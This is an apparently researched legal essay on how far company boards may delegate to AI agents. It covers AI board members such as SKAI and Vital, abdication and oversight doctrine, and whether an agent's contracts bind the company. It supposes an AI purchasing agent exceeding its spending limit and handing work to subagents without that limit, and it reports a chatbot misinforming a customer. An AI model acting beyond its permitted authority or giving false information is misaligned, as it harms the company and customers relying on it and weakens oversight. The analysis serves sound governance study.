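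## What company directors may not hand over

Company directors may delegate far more of their powers than most officials can. A manufacturer's board, for example, can leave the choice of steel supplier to someone else. But company law requires the board to make some decisions itself, and American lawyers call it abdication when directors hand those over. Directors must also supervise whatever they delegate, so a board can be at fault even if it was entitled to delegate the work.

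### Who may be a director

Many of the largest American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so its company law matters well beyond the state. Section 141(b) of the Delaware General Corporation Law requires every director to be a natural person. Australia also requires directors to be individuals, and Germany has the same rule for members of the management board that runs a public company.

British law is looser. *The rise of AI board members* (Bana and Julka, 2026) points out that the Companies Act 2006 requires at least one director to be an individual. Another company can therefore hold a seat, but an AI agent cannot because it is not a legal person. A British company that always followed an AI agent's recommendations could perhaps hold the seat instead, but it would need a human director of its own.

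These rules determine who can legally be a director. They don't stop a company from calling its software a board member, and several companies have done so.

### Three AI systems with board titles

Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, went furthest by adding an AI system, SKAI, to its board in September 2025. Samruk-Kazyna's announcement, *First in the Region* (2025), and the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's account of SKAI's first meeting, *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors*, both called it a "digital independent member" with voting rights. The fund's chief executive said that SKAI "voted on all the items" at that meeting, according to *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026).

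Those votes probably had no legal effect. Kazakhstan's law on joint-stock companies allows only natural persons to be directors. The fund has argued that a special statute lets its sole shareholder, the government, elect the board. Ospanov (2025), in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, replies that this statute determines who elects the directors but doesn't change the ordinary rules on who is eligible. That reading is more natural, and Birchall reports that the country's financial regulator also considers the appointment unlawful.

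Later documents describe SKAI more cautiously. The fund first told the stock exchange that SKAI was an independent director, but Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* lists it as one of eight members and not as one of the four independent ones. Leaving it out of the independent group seems right, since SKAI runs on a supercomputer belonging to one of the fund's companies. Samruk-Kazyna's *Artificial Intelligence as a Strategic Tool* describes a platform that improves the board's analysis and does not mention a vote. A draft listing document for the state railway, HKEX's *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder*, calls SKAI "an additional member on a pilot basis". SKAI has taken part in six meetings, according to Samruk-Kazyna's *Annual Report 2025*.

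The board has seven human members, so SKAI's vote could change a result only if they split four to three. But the procedure could be challenged even when its vote made no difference. Ospanov notes that directors in Kazakhstan may not delegate their functions, and that someone has to upload SKAI's documents and perhaps sign its ballot when the board votes by post. The board decides on bond issues and large purchases of shares, so Ospanov advises investors to get written assurances of compensation in case a court sets a decision aside.

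Aiden Insight, the AI system of Abu Dhabi's International Holding Company, attends meetings as a "non-voting observer", according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Artificial Intelligence Board Observer Appointed by International Holding Board of Directors*.

The oldest example, and the most often misreported, is Vital, an algorithm that the Hong Kong investment fund Deep Knowledge Ventures announced in 2014 as "an equal member of its Board of Directors". *Talk About Board Diversity! An Artificial Intelligence Director!* (2014) quotes the press release. Bana and Julka write that Vital earned voting rights, and cite a 2017 Nikkei article. But in that article, reposted as Appier's *Artificial intelligence gets a seat in the boardroom*, the fund's managing partner, Dmitry Kaminskiy, said that Vital had "observer status", but that the board had agreed not to make any investment Vital did not support.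 Hong Kong law never recognised Vital as a director, according to Duke University's *When Machines Call the Shots* (2023).

How much power a company has given to software depends on what happens when the directors disagree with the software. Vital had no vote, but it could block any investment as long as the board kept to its agreement. SKAI had a vote of doubtful validity, and the human members could nearly always outvote it.

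### Abdication in Delaware

Section 141(a) of the Delaware General Corporation Law requires a company's business to be "managed by or under the direction of a board of directors", unless the statute or the company's certificate of incorporation (its charter) provides otherwise. The phrase "under the direction of" allows managers and employees to do nearly all the work, but the board must keep the power to direct them.

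Courts enforce this limit with a test from *Abercrombie v. Davies*, a 1956 decision of Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears disputes about company law. An arrangement is invalid if it takes away, "in a very substantial way", the directors' duty to use their own best judgment on management matters.

*Grimes v. Donald* (1996) shows how much power a board can hand over without failing the test. James Donald ran DSC Communications, a maker of telephone equipment, under a contract that made him responsible for the company's general management. He could leave and collect a payment if he believed in good faith that the board was interfering unreasonably. C. L. Grimes, a shareholder, put the payment at up to $20 million and argued that the directors had abdicated their duties because they would be afraid to overrule Donald.

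The Delaware Supreme Court disagreed. It reasoned that many contracts make it expensive for a board to change its mind, and that an informed decision to delegate is itself an exercise of business judgment. The directors could still overrule or dismiss Donald if they were willing to pay.

The *Grimes* ruling helps boards that use AI agents. A company may depend so heavily on its purchasing software that switching it off would halt production for a week. Under *Grimes*, that disruption would not by itself amount to abdication. It could be abdication if the board had promised never to switch the software off, or if nobody at the company still knew how to buy steel without it, because the directors could not then really use their power to switch it off. No Delaware court appears to have decided either kind of case.

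### The Moelis dispute

The most detailed recent discussion of the test comes from a dispute over Moelis & Company, an investment bank. The day before its shares began trading in 2014, the bank signed an agreement with its founder, Ken Moelis. The board needed his written consent before taking 18 kinds of action, which covered almost everything a board does. Other terms required the directors to recommend his candidates for the board and to put them on every committee in proportion to their numbers.

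A pension fund that owned shares in the company sued in 2023. The company argued that all contracts limit a board's freedom, so if an exclusive supply contract is lawful, a court has no principled way to strike down the contract in dispute.

In *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company* (2024), Vice Chancellor Laster rejected that argument and applied the test in two steps. A court first considers whether the contract is part of the company's internal governance or an ordinary commercial deal, because the *Abercrombie* test applies only to internal governance. This agreement had no underlying commercial transaction, ran indefinitely and gave the board no right to end it. The consent requirements failed the test because the directors could manage the company only as far as Moelis allowed.

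The company also argued that Moelis could only veto proposals, not make decisions. Laster answered with a line from an earlier case, "the power to review is the power to decide". He accepted that directors may freely choose to follow someone's advice, but a contract that stops them from acting without that person's approval is different.

Laster's distinction helps in judging AI systems. If Delaware law had applied, the Deep Knowledge Ventures board's agreement to wait for Vital's support would have looked like one of Moelis's consent rights, except that the directors had apparently made it among themselves and could drop it at the next meeting. That makes it closer to advice they had chosen to follow. A licence that let a software vendor insist on the AI agent's approval for five years would be much harder to defend.

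Delaware's legislature responded before the appeal was over by adding Section 122(18), which took effect in August 2024. It lets a company make contracts with current or future shareholders that restrict what the company may do or require someone's consent before it acts. An agreement like Moelis's can now be valid without appearing in the charter, but the section did not apply to the pending case.

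In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed Laster's decision. It held that the agreement was at most voidable, meaning valid until someone successfully challenged it, and that the pension fund had sued too late. The Court did not rule that the consent requirements satisfied section 141(a), so Laster's analysis is still worth reading.

Section 122(18) is of little help to a company that wants to share power with an AI agent, because it covers contracts with shareholders, and a software vendor usually isn't one. It also refers to consent from "persons or bodies", and an AI agent is not a person. A shareholder could perhaps demand a right of consent and then use software to decide when to give it, but the right would still belong to the shareholder. Directors deciding whether to sign such a contract would still owe the company their fiduciary duties of care and loyalty.

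### Decisions the board must make itself

The abdication test is vague about which decisions matter most. According to Duke University, Delaware courts want the "heart of the management" to stay with the board, and most countries have a similar rule but no clear list of what it covers. Specific statutory duties are a better guide, because some decisions have no legal effect unless the board makes them.

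| Decision in a Delaware company | Who may make it | What an AI agent could do |
|---|---|---|
| Approving a merger and recommending it to shareholders | The full board | Value the other company and compare drafts |
| Proposing a change to the charter | The full board | Draft the wording |
| Declaring a dividend | The board or a committee of directors | Forecast how much cash the company will need |
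| Issuing new shares | The board, or a person or body acting within limits it has set | Calculate a price |
| Buying ordinary supplies | Officers and employees under the board's direction | Negotiate and, within limits, sign |

When Microsoft bought the game company Activision Blizzard, Activision's board approved a draft merger agreement with several parts missing. In 2024 the Delaware Court of Chancery let a shareholder's challenge go ahead because the statute required the board to approve an essentially complete agreement. The legislature responded by allowing boards to approve a "substantially final" version. Even under the relaxed rule, directors could not tell an AI agent to settle the price of a merger and treat the result as already approved.

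The rule on issuing shares is a good model for delegation to software. Since 2022 a board has been able to let someone else issue shares if its resolution fixes a maximum number, a time period and a minimum price. The board makes the choices that could hurt existing shareholders, and the other person acts within those limits. An AI agent probably doesn't count as a "person or body" under the statute, but a finance director who holds the authority could use one.

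No statute reserves supply contracts for the board, and employees sign them every day. A large contract may be different, though. If steel makes up most of a manufacturer's costs, a ten-year commitment to one supplier may be the company's most important decision of the decade, even if it takes the form of a purchase order.

### Britain, Australia and Germany

Section 173 of Britain's Companies Act requires each director to "exercise independent judgment". Directors may take and follow advice, as long as they decide for themselves whether to follow it. The section also lets them act as the company's constitution authorises, and the constitution normally authorises delegation.

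The model articles, the standard constitution that many British companies use, let directors delegate their powers to a "person or committee". Duke University doubts that AI counts as either. A board can avoid this problem by delegating the power to a purchasing manager who uses the software, or by changing the articles. Giving authority to a person who uses an AI agent as a tool is easier to defend than trying to give it to the agent itself.

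British law can also impose duties on a "shadow director", a person whose instructions the company's directors are accustomed to follow. An AI agent could not be one. But if a board habitually did whatever its software recommended, and a controlling shareholder wrote the software's instructions, a court might well treat that shareholder as a shadow director. A software vendor would try to use the exemption for professional advisers.

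Australia's Corporations Act lets directors delegate to a committee, a director, an employee or "any other person", so it also leaves out software. Directors are responsible for what their delegate does as if they had done it themselves, unless they reasonably believed that the delegate would act properly and, after making suitable inquiries, that the delegate was reliable and competent. Even if this rule doesn't expressly cover AI agents, a careful board would make the same inquiries before using one.

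In Germany, section 76 of the Stock Corporation Act requires the management board to run the company "on its own responsibility". German lawyers take this to mean that the board must keep leadership decisions, such as overall planning and filling the most senior posts, though others may prepare and carry out those decisions. Section 93 protects managers who make a business decision if they could reasonably believe they had adequate information and were acting for the company's good.

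That protection resembles Delaware's business judgment rule, under which courts presume that directors acted carefully and in good faith, and so don't second-guess decisions that turn out badly. But a shareholder suing in Delaware has to overcome that presumption, whereas German managers bear the burden of proving that they took proper care. A German board that can't reconstruct why its AI agent bought the steel could lose for that reason alone.

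### Using an AI system that nobody can explain

Many AI systems are opaque, meaning nobody can trace why they gave a particular answer. Langenbucher, a German company law scholar, argues in *Ownership and Trust* that a board doesn't abdicate merely by using such a system to shape its decisions. Shareholders have always accepted that directors work with uncertainty and get outside help. In return, the law requires "ownership", by which Langenbucher means that directors must in the end make the decision their own. She finds this idea in section 76 and in Delaware's section 141(a). Bana and Julka agree that a system need not be fully explainable before a board may use it.

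This seems correct but incomplete. Directors can't explain how an experienced trader senses that prices are about to fall, and no court has required them to.

Langenbucher's other idea is "trust", the freedom shareholders and courts give directors, which varies with the decision. If an AI system suggests a business idea, courts should hardly intervene, because directors have wide discretion and will develop the idea themselves. If an opaque system assesses whether the company is obeying the law, a judge should look much more closely, because directors have little discretion. A system that sets the price of a company's first public share offering falls between the two, because the decision is commercial but the software has largely made it.

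Montagnani and Passador (2026) worry more about the courts in *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0 in the EU AI Act*. Judges defer to directors because they assume that the directors, even when wrong, are the main decision-makers. That reason for deference disappears if a system in effect made the choice and the directors neither understood nor questioned it. A court that deferred anyway would protect directors who had abdicated the decision as though they had exercised discretion.

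Montagnani and Passador also doubt that paperwork can solve the problem. The EU's AI Act does not regulate boards directly, but it pushes companies towards more documentation and formal oversight. They fear that this will produce what the sociologist Michael Power called "rituals of verification", in which a complete file replaces thought. They would keep the business judgment rule and add no new duties. They think deference remains justified where software supports human judgment rather than replacing it.

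Both positions depend on directors making the decision their own, but they differ over how much a court should assume. Langenbucher's principle is convincing, but "ownership" is easy to claim afterwards, and board minutes will nearly always record that the board considered the matter carefully. Montagnani and Passador are right that a judge needs some evidence of ownership before deferring to the board. Useful evidence would include questions directors asked management about the system, alternatives they compared, or an occasion when they rejected the system's advice.

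This warning applies less well to everyday operations. The board of a large manufacturer never chose individual suppliers, so it gives up no judgment of its own when an AI agent starts choosing them. The board makes its own business decision when it passes the resolution authorizing the agent, and a court can examine how carefully the directors made that decision.

### The case for "artificial fiduciaries"

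Li, an American law professor, would go further and let AI systems serve as directors. Li made the proposal in *Artificial Fiduciaries* (2024), and Heminway reviews it in *Bots as Corporate Directors?* (2026). Human directors who are supposed to be independent often have social or financial ties to the managers they supervise. Li thinks an AI system could be more independent and could improve weak boards. Under the proposal, AI directors would always be a minority on the board and would act "in a capacity between a human fiduciary and a tool".

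The proposal would require states to pass legislation dropping the rule that directors must be natural persons and setting a minimum number of human directors. Li also suggests rules on AI directors' terms and voting rights, and a right for shareholders to sue them.

Li anticipates many of the objections. Programmers and training data can introduce bias, the system may only seem neutral, and human directors may give its opinion too much weight. The board could also lose some of its moral judgment and concern for the long term. Li answers with procedures for choosing and evaluating the system, and with technical safeguards. Heminway thinks many questions remain open, and was not persuaded to suggest an AI colleague to any board she sits on or advises. She also asks how much Li's idea differs from directors' current use of public AI tools that nobody has adapted for the purpose.

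The weakest part of the plan is the right to sue. An AI system has no money, so a shareholder who won would collect nothing unless an insurer or the vendor had to pay. An older proposal by Bainbridge and Henderson, on which Li builds, avoids this problem by letting a professional firm with its own assets serve as the board. The firm could use as much AI as it liked. An AI system may also be less independent than claimed. Duke University notes that it has no interests of its own but may reflect the biases of whoever controls it, and at most companies that would be the management it was meant to supervise.

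A company can get much of the benefit of AI without giving it a vote. Bana and Julka describe an experiment at Giesswein, an Austrian company, in which AI took part in executive meetings. It was most useful for interrupting habitual thinking and slowing decisions down, and it worked only when the executives engaged with it critically. Birchall reports that a director at a company that often buys others asks AI to argue against every deal. Birchall also cites a survey of more than 400 directors and senior executives, in which 49 percent of the directors said their boards were reviewing which decisions people should keep.

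### Relying on what the software says

Section 141(e) of the Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on company records and on reports from officers and employees. It also covers advice from "any other person" if the directors reasonably believe the matter is within that person's expertise and if the company chose the person with reasonable care.

An AI agent is not a person, so its advice probably doesn't qualify as expert advice under the section. A purchasing manager's report qualifies as an employee's report even if the manager used AI to write it. The protection then depends on good faith. Directors who know the manager forwards the AI's output without reading it would have trouble claiming they relied on the manager.

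Langenbucher explains why treating AI as just another expert would be a mistake. Section 141(e) and its German counterpart assume that directors can follow an expert's reasoning or ask for an explanation, discuss it critically, and check whether the conclusion is plausible. An opaque system provides no traditional explanation, and its errors are hard to estimate. Her slides also list the lack of real conversation with a language model as a problem. That point is outdated, since directors can now discuss a recommendation with a model for as long as they like. But the model's explanations, like the one in the warehouse worker's letter, may not give the real reasons.

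The March 2026 Delaware case *Fortis Advisors v. Krafton* shows how conversations with AI can look to a court. The South Korean company Krafton had bought the game studio Unknown Worlds for $500 million and promised up to $250 million more if the studio earned enough. The studio's leaders kept control of its operations, and Krafton could dismiss them only for good cause. As the extra payment became likely, Krafton's chief executive asked ChatGPT for ways to avoid it, and the company later removed the leaders. Vice Chancellor Lori Will held that Krafton had no valid cause and ordered it to reinstate the studio's chief executive.

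The case concerned a breach of contract, so the court did not decide when directors may rely on AI. But the chatbot's advice was no defence, and the chat record helped show what Krafton was trying to do. A board should assume that a court may read both its questions to an AI system and the answers.

Work from Duke University suggests that directors' duty to be well informed could eventually grow into a duty to use AI for some decisions, although in 2023 the costs were still too high to justify one. Those costs have since fallen a great deal. A board that bought steel without running a widely used AI price forecast could find that choice hard to explain, but even a board with a duty to consult the forecast would not have to follow it.

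### The duty of oversight

Directors must oversee the tasks they delegate. In Delaware this duty of oversight is named after *In re Caremark* (1996), a case about a healthcare company that paid about $250 million after employees made illegal payments to doctors. Under the current rule, directors are liable if they made no real effort to set up a system for reporting serious risks, or if they set one up and then consciously ignored its reports.

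The standard is hard for shareholders to meet because it requires bad faith, not just ordinary carelessness. Most large Delaware companies also have a charter provision that frees directors from paying damages for careless decisions. But shareholders sometimes succeed. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) arose after three people died after eating contaminated Blue Bell ice cream. The Delaware Supreme Court let a claim against the directors proceed because the board seemed to have no system of its own for monitoring food safety, the most important risk an ice cream maker faces.

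*Caremark* claims mostly concern breaches of the law. Courts are much more reluctant to hold directors liable for failing to notice a bad business risk, and in 2009 the Court of Chancery dismissed claims that Citigroup's directors should have seen the danger in its mortgage investments. An AI agent that overpays for steel causes a business loss. If it buys from a supplier under sanctions or fixes prices with a competitor's agent, it exposes the company to prosecution, and shareholders will ask whether the board had any way of finding out.

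In Britain, a director can be disqualified for failing to supervise, even without proof of bad faith. Barings, a London bank, collapsed in 1995 after Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore, lost more than £800 million in trades that he hid from his superiors. The High Court disqualified several of the bank's former directors, holding that directors may delegate and may trust their subordinates to a reasonable extent, but must still supervise them. Leeson had been in charge of both trading and the office that recorded the trades. A company makes the same mistake if it lets an AI agent sign contracts and also write the only report on what it has signed.

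The Australian case *ASIC v Bekier* (2026) again raised the question of how far directors may trust what managers send them. Australia's corporate regulator sued former directors and executives of Star Entertainment, a casino group, over its dealings with customers reported to have links to crime. The Federal Court found that the former chief executive, Matt Bekier, and the former general counsel had breached their duty of care, but it dismissed the case against the non-executive directors. The regulator had alleged, among other things, that the executives did not pass serious information on to the board.

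That result offers outside directors some comfort, because it suggests that a court won't expect them to discover what managers have kept from them. It is less reassuring for managers who run an AI agent. If the agent summarises its own work for the board and leaves out a worrying contract, the software can't be liable, so attention will turn to the executive who chose to rely on its summary. Directors also can't plead that there was too much to read. In the *Centro* case (2011), which concerned accounts that misclassified large debts, an Australian court had already held that directors must read and understand the accounts they approve and can control how much information they receive.

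### A resolution for the contracting agent

If the invented manufacturer is a Delaware company, its board probably did not abdicate its duties by adopting the resolution, which limits each contract to $500,000 and one year. Buying supplies is ordinary business, the limits are modest, and the directors can cancel the resolution at their next meeting. The business judgment rule should protect their decision if they first asked how well the agent worked and what could go wrong.

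A different resolution might fail if it put the agent in charge of all purchasing for five years and promised the vendor that the board would not intervene, because the directors would have given up their own judgment on a large part of the business. A court would have to decide whether the vendor's licence was an ordinary commercial contract or, as with Moelis's agreement, a way of governing the company. The promise not to intervene would point towards the latter.

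The actual resolution has a practical weakness, because it limits each contract but not the total. The agent could buy $4 million of steel by signing eight contracts for $500,000 each, and no single contract would break the rule. Ten such contracts a day would commit the company to $5 million daily. A more careful board would add several terms:

- The purchasing director, a named person, holds the authority and uses the agent to exercise it. This avoids the question of whether software can be a delegate.
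- The agent may commit no more than $3 million a month in total and $1 million to any one supplier.
- The company's payment and signing systems enforce the limits, so that the agent cannot exceed them by misreading its instructions.
- Someone outside the purchasing department receives a list of signed contracts directly from those systems each week, and reports attempts to exceed the limits to the board.
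- The purchasing director can suspend the agent at any time, and its authority ends after a year unless the board renews it.

The figures are invented, and a larger company could set them much higher. The directors need to have considered the worst case and decided that the company can afford it.

The $4 million steel contract exceeded even the original limits. Agency law determines whether it binds the company, but shareholders may also blame the directors for the loss. A claim for abdication would be weak because the board never authorised the purchase. A *Caremark* claim would also be weak because the loss came from a fall in steel prices, not from breaking the law.

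The directors would be in more trouble if they had received a warning. Suppose a report in March showed that the agent had signed a $700,000 contract, and the board didn't discuss it. In Delaware the shareholders would still have to prove bad faith, and a single missed warning about a business risk might not be enough. A British or Australian court would consider whether a reasonably careful director would have acted on the report. In Germany management board members would have to show that they had taken proper care, which would be difficult if nobody had asked why the limit had failed.

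## When an AI agent's act binds the company

The steel supplier needs to show that the contract binds the manufacturer, not that the manufacturer's directors supervised their AI agent badly. The manufacturer can reply that no person there agreed to the deal, or that the agent had no permission to sign anything above $500,000. The first reply almost always fails, but the second sometimes works, depending mainly on what the supplier knew or should have known.

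### Contracts that nobody reads

Courts dealt with contracts made by machines long before AI agents existed. In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), the English judge Lord Denning reasoned that the owner of a ticket machine makes an offer by holding it out as ready to take money, and the customer accepts by paying. In a 2007 case about software that issued insurance policies under rules the insurers had set, the English High Court held that a policy could bind an insurer before the insurer knew about it, because the insurer had invited brokers to use the software. The Singapore Court of Appeal discussed both cases in a 2020 dispute over automated trading.

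In the United States, the federal E-SIGN Act bars courts from refusing to enforce a contract solely because an "electronic agent" helped make it, so long as the software's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound" (U.S. Code, *General rule of validity*, 2010). The law firm Baker McKenzie thinks the definition of an electronic agent is broad enough to cover modern AI agents, but notes that courts still have to decide when attribution is appropriate.

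State law is more detailed. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, every state except New York has adopted the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a template from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. Under section 14, two companies' programs can form a contract even if nobody knew what the programs were doing or reviewed the terms. The drafters' comments explain that the necessary intention "flows from the programing and use of the machine". If a company's computer orders goods when stocks run low, for example, the order is the company's own act.

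The drafters were thinking of software that stays within its programming. But they acknowledged that AI might one day "act autonomously, and not just automatically", and expected courts to interpret the Act accordingly. They left questions of authority and mistake to ordinary law, so the Act rules out the manufacturer's first reply but does not settle the second.

The United Nations' trade law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted a model law on automated contracting in July 2024. It has no legal force until a country enacts it. Article 7 attributes a system's action to whoever uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure (UNCITRAL, 2025). Relevant factors include who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The user can't escape attribution just because the result was unexpected. The drafters avoided calling a system's output a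 "decision" because they didn't want to imply that software has a will of its own.

### Why the manufacturer might prefer a legal agent

The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American agency law, treats computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", not as agents. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, points out that the Restatement qualifies this with the words "at present" and cites only one article in support. Some scholars disagree with the Restatement, arguing that agency law already handles agents who use discretion and depart from their instructions. Others think applying agency law would needlessly complicate disputes about software.

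A company can be worse off if the law treats its software as a tool rather than an agent. A principal can usually escape a contract that its human agent had neither actual nor apparent authority to sign. But a tool has no authority to exceed, so an order the software places is the company's own, as if the purchasing director had typed an extra zero. To escape the order, the company would have to rely on the law of mistake, which is narrower.

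Courts may be able to avoid choosing between these views by asking what authority the people using the software had, or how the company's conduct looked to the supplier. UNCITRAL's model law allows this approach because it does not displace agency law.

### Actual and apparent authority

An agent has actual authority to do what the principal has expressly or impliedly allowed. It has apparent authority if the principal's words or conduct lead someone else to reasonably believe that the agent has authority.

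The appearance of authority has to come from the principal. If the manufacturer's AI agent wrote, "I can sign contracts of any size," that sentence alone would not give it apparent authority. But the company gave the agent the purchasing department's email address and honoured its earlier orders, and a supplier can reasonably infer authority from that. Baker McKenzie therefore advises companies to consider the access they give an AI agent and how they present its authority to others.

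An internal limit reduces an agent's actual authority, but not its apparent authority if outsiders don't know about the limit. This is fair because the supplier cannot read the manufacturer's board resolutions, but the manufacturer could easily have told its suppliers about the limit. Australian company law similarly lets outsiders assume that anyone a company holds out as its agent has the powers such agents customarily exercise, unless the outsiders know or suspect otherwise. It is unclear whether "anyone" could include software.

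### A $400,000 order for boxes

Suppose the manufacturer's purchasing director also lets the AI agent buy packaging, with a limit of $50,000 per order. The agent misreads a sales forecast and orders $400,000 worth of cardboard boxes. The order is within the board's $500,000 limit but above the director's, so the agent has no express authority to place it.

| What else happened | Probable result |
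|---|---|
| The company had told the supplier that orders above $50,000 need the director's signature | No contract, because the supplier knew about the limit |
| The supplier knew of no limit, and the company had paid for three earlier orders of $200,000 to $350,000 | A binding contract, through apparent authority |
| This was the supplier's first order from the company, for far more boxes than such a factory could use | Uncertain, because a reasonable supplier would probably have checked |
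| The director learned about the order, accepted the boxes and let the factory use them | A binding contract, through ratification |

Ratification is approval after the event. It can be silent, but the person approving must have the necessary authority and know the important facts. If the company's accounting software automatically paid the first invoice before any manager noticed the order, that payment would be weak evidence of ratification. It could still strengthen the supplier's case on the next large order, because to an outsider the company would appear to have approved the first.

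A company that breaks a binding contract may owe less than the full price. If the company refuses the boxes and the supplier resells them for $320,000, the company would normally owe the $80,000 difference from the contract price, plus the costs of the resale.

If the contract does not bind the company, the supplier is worse off than if it had dealt with a human agent. A person who acts for a principal without authority can be liable to the other side for implying that they had it. Software has no assets, so the supplier would have to find a claim against whoever deployed or sold it.

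The steel contract is harder because it is larger and lasts three years. If the supplier had previously sold to the manufacturer one quarter at a time, the sudden change should have prompted it to call the purchasing director. The supplier's case is much stronger if three-year contracts are common in the steel trade and the manufacturer had honoured the agent's other large orders. It is stronger still if a manager knew about the contract and accepted several deliveries before prices fell, because a company can't wait to see how the market moves before deciding whether its agent had authority.

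A company can protect itself most cheaply by telling suppliers in advance about the limit on its agent's authority. It may not want to reveal how much the agent can spend, because suppliers could use this in negotiations. It could instead announce that every order above a certain size needs a named person's signature, and keep its target prices private. Ashfords' *Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a clear framework of authority once a procurement assistant moves from comparing suppliers' terms to accepting changes to them.

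### Whose knowledge counts when programs trade

The manufacturer might also argue that it made a mistake and that the supplier took advantage of it. The leading case on this argument is *Quoine v B2C2*, the Singapore trading dispute.

B2C2 used a program to trade on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017, a fault cut off the exchange's outside price data, and B2C2's program sold ether at a preset fallback price, about 250 times its market value in bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, although its own terms described completed orders as "irreversible". B2C2 sued, and Quoine argued that the buyers, whose orders had also gone through automatically, would never have knowingly agreed to such a price.

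In Singapore, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knew about the mistake. It is voidable, meaning a court can set it aside, if the other side should have known about the mistake and behaved unconscionably. Both tests are hard to apply to trades made by programs, because a program's owner may not know about a trade until it is over.

WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading* explains that the Court of Appeal asked whether the programmer had known, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would ever accept the program's offer, and had acted to take advantage of that. The relevant period ran from the writing of the program until the contract was made, so a programmer who discovers a problem after writing the program can't ignore it. B2C2's programmer had set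 the price as a precaution against missing market data and had no plan to exploit a mistake. Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) reported that a majority of four judges held Quoine liable. The dissenting judge, Lord Mance, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on seeing the prices.

The mistake must also concern a term of the contract. In *Smith v Hughes* (1871), a racehorse trainer bought new oats, believing they were old. The English court held that the sale could be undone only if the seller knew the trainer thought the contract required old oats. Knowing that he thought the oats were old was not enough. This rule would hurt the manufacturer, because its AI agent was right about the price, quantity and length of the steel contract and wrong only about how much steel the company needed. The manufacturer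 therefore has a more promising argument about authority, because a supplier that knew the agent was exceeding its limit could not rely on apparent authority.

*Quoine* concerned deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* asks whose state of mind should count when the software is less predictable and nobody is involved when the contract is made. Suppose the steel supplier also used an AI agent, and its records included the note "this buyer appears to have misread its own forecast". No programmer knew that, but a court could reasonably treat the note as something the supplier had the means to discover. UNCITRAL considered a general rule on state of mind but left it to judges. Delaware's draft bill on AI-managed companies would use presumptions about intent.

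UNCITRAL offers countries an optional rule on unexpected actions. Under Article 8, a supplier could not rely on an AI agent's action if the company could not reasonably have expected it and the supplier knew, or should have known, that the company did not expect it. This is more generous to the company than *Smith v Hughes* because it doesn't require a mistake about a term. The manufacturer might still fail the first condition, because a company that sets a spending limit but leaves its software technically able to exceed it would struggle to show that the excess was unforeseeable.

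### Wrong information from a chatbot

A company can be liable for what its software tells people even if the software made no agreement on its behalf. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Jake Moffatt had booked a flight after a grandmother's death. Air Canada's chatbot suggested that customers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards, but the airline did not allow this and refused a refund.

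Air Canada denied responsibility for the chatbot's information. The tribunal understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity". It rejected this defence and held that the chatbot was just part of Air Canada's website (Low, 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*). It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded $650.88 in damages (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*).

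The tribunal in *Moffatt* compensated the claimant for relying on information given carelessly. The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, not breach of contract, so the ruling does not prove that a chatbot's promises bind a company, although commentators sometimes cite it for that. It is also a small claims ruling that other courts need not follow. Its reasoning could still help a supplier that spent money because an AI agent had wrongly claimed to have authority, even if no contract resulted.

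The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) takes a similar view. Under its guidance *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, published on 9 March 2026, a business is responsible for what an AI agent does in the same way as for what an employee does, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. The CMA tells businesses to test their agents, check the agents' work regularly and fix problems quickly, especially when an agent deals with many people or vulnerable customers. Breaking consumer law can lead to a fine of up to 10 percent of worldwide turnover. The guidance is not legally binding, according to RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, and since it concerns consumers, it would not help a steel company.

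A 2025 California law prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or blame someone else's carelessness.

An AI agent may need more than its user's permission to act on a website. Amazon sued Perplexity, whose AI browser shopped on Amazon through customers' accounts. Baker McKenzie reported that a federal court provisionally ordered the agent off the site, finding that Amazon was likely to win under computer-access laws. At that stage, the court did not accept that an agent automatically inherits its user's right to enter a website. As of June 2026, the order was on hold pending an appeal. The case concerns access, not whether the agent's purchases were valid, but a company could face the same objection if its purchasing agent used a supplier's website against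 the supplier's rules.

### Why AI agents are hard to control

Making the company liable gives it a reason to control its AI agent, but Kolt argues that the usual ways of controlling human agents work poorly on software.

Incentives are the first difficulty. A company can offer a human buyer a bonus or threaten dismissal, but an AI agent doesn't necessarily care about money. Developers could perhaps make it care, but an agent with its own financial interests might put them ahead of its user's, which is the conflict agency law is meant to prevent. Kolt adds that harm from AI agents often comes from a lack of competence, which a bonus wouldn't fix.

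Monitoring AI agents is difficult because they work quickly, on a large scale and sometimes in surprising ways. If people check everything an agent does, the company loses much of the benefit of using it. Other AI systems could check the agent's work, but they may fail too, and people may trust their results too much. Enforcement is a more basic problem because it is unclear how a fine or a damaged reputation would affect software.

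An AI agent may also pass work to other agents. Under the common law, a human agent can normally appoint a subagent only if they reasonably believe the principal consents, or in an emergency when they can't reach the principal. Kolt asks how this should apply to software that creates its own subagents. If the manufacturer's agent gave the steel negotiations to a second program that hadn't been given the $500,000 limit, the company might not know which program had agreed to the price.

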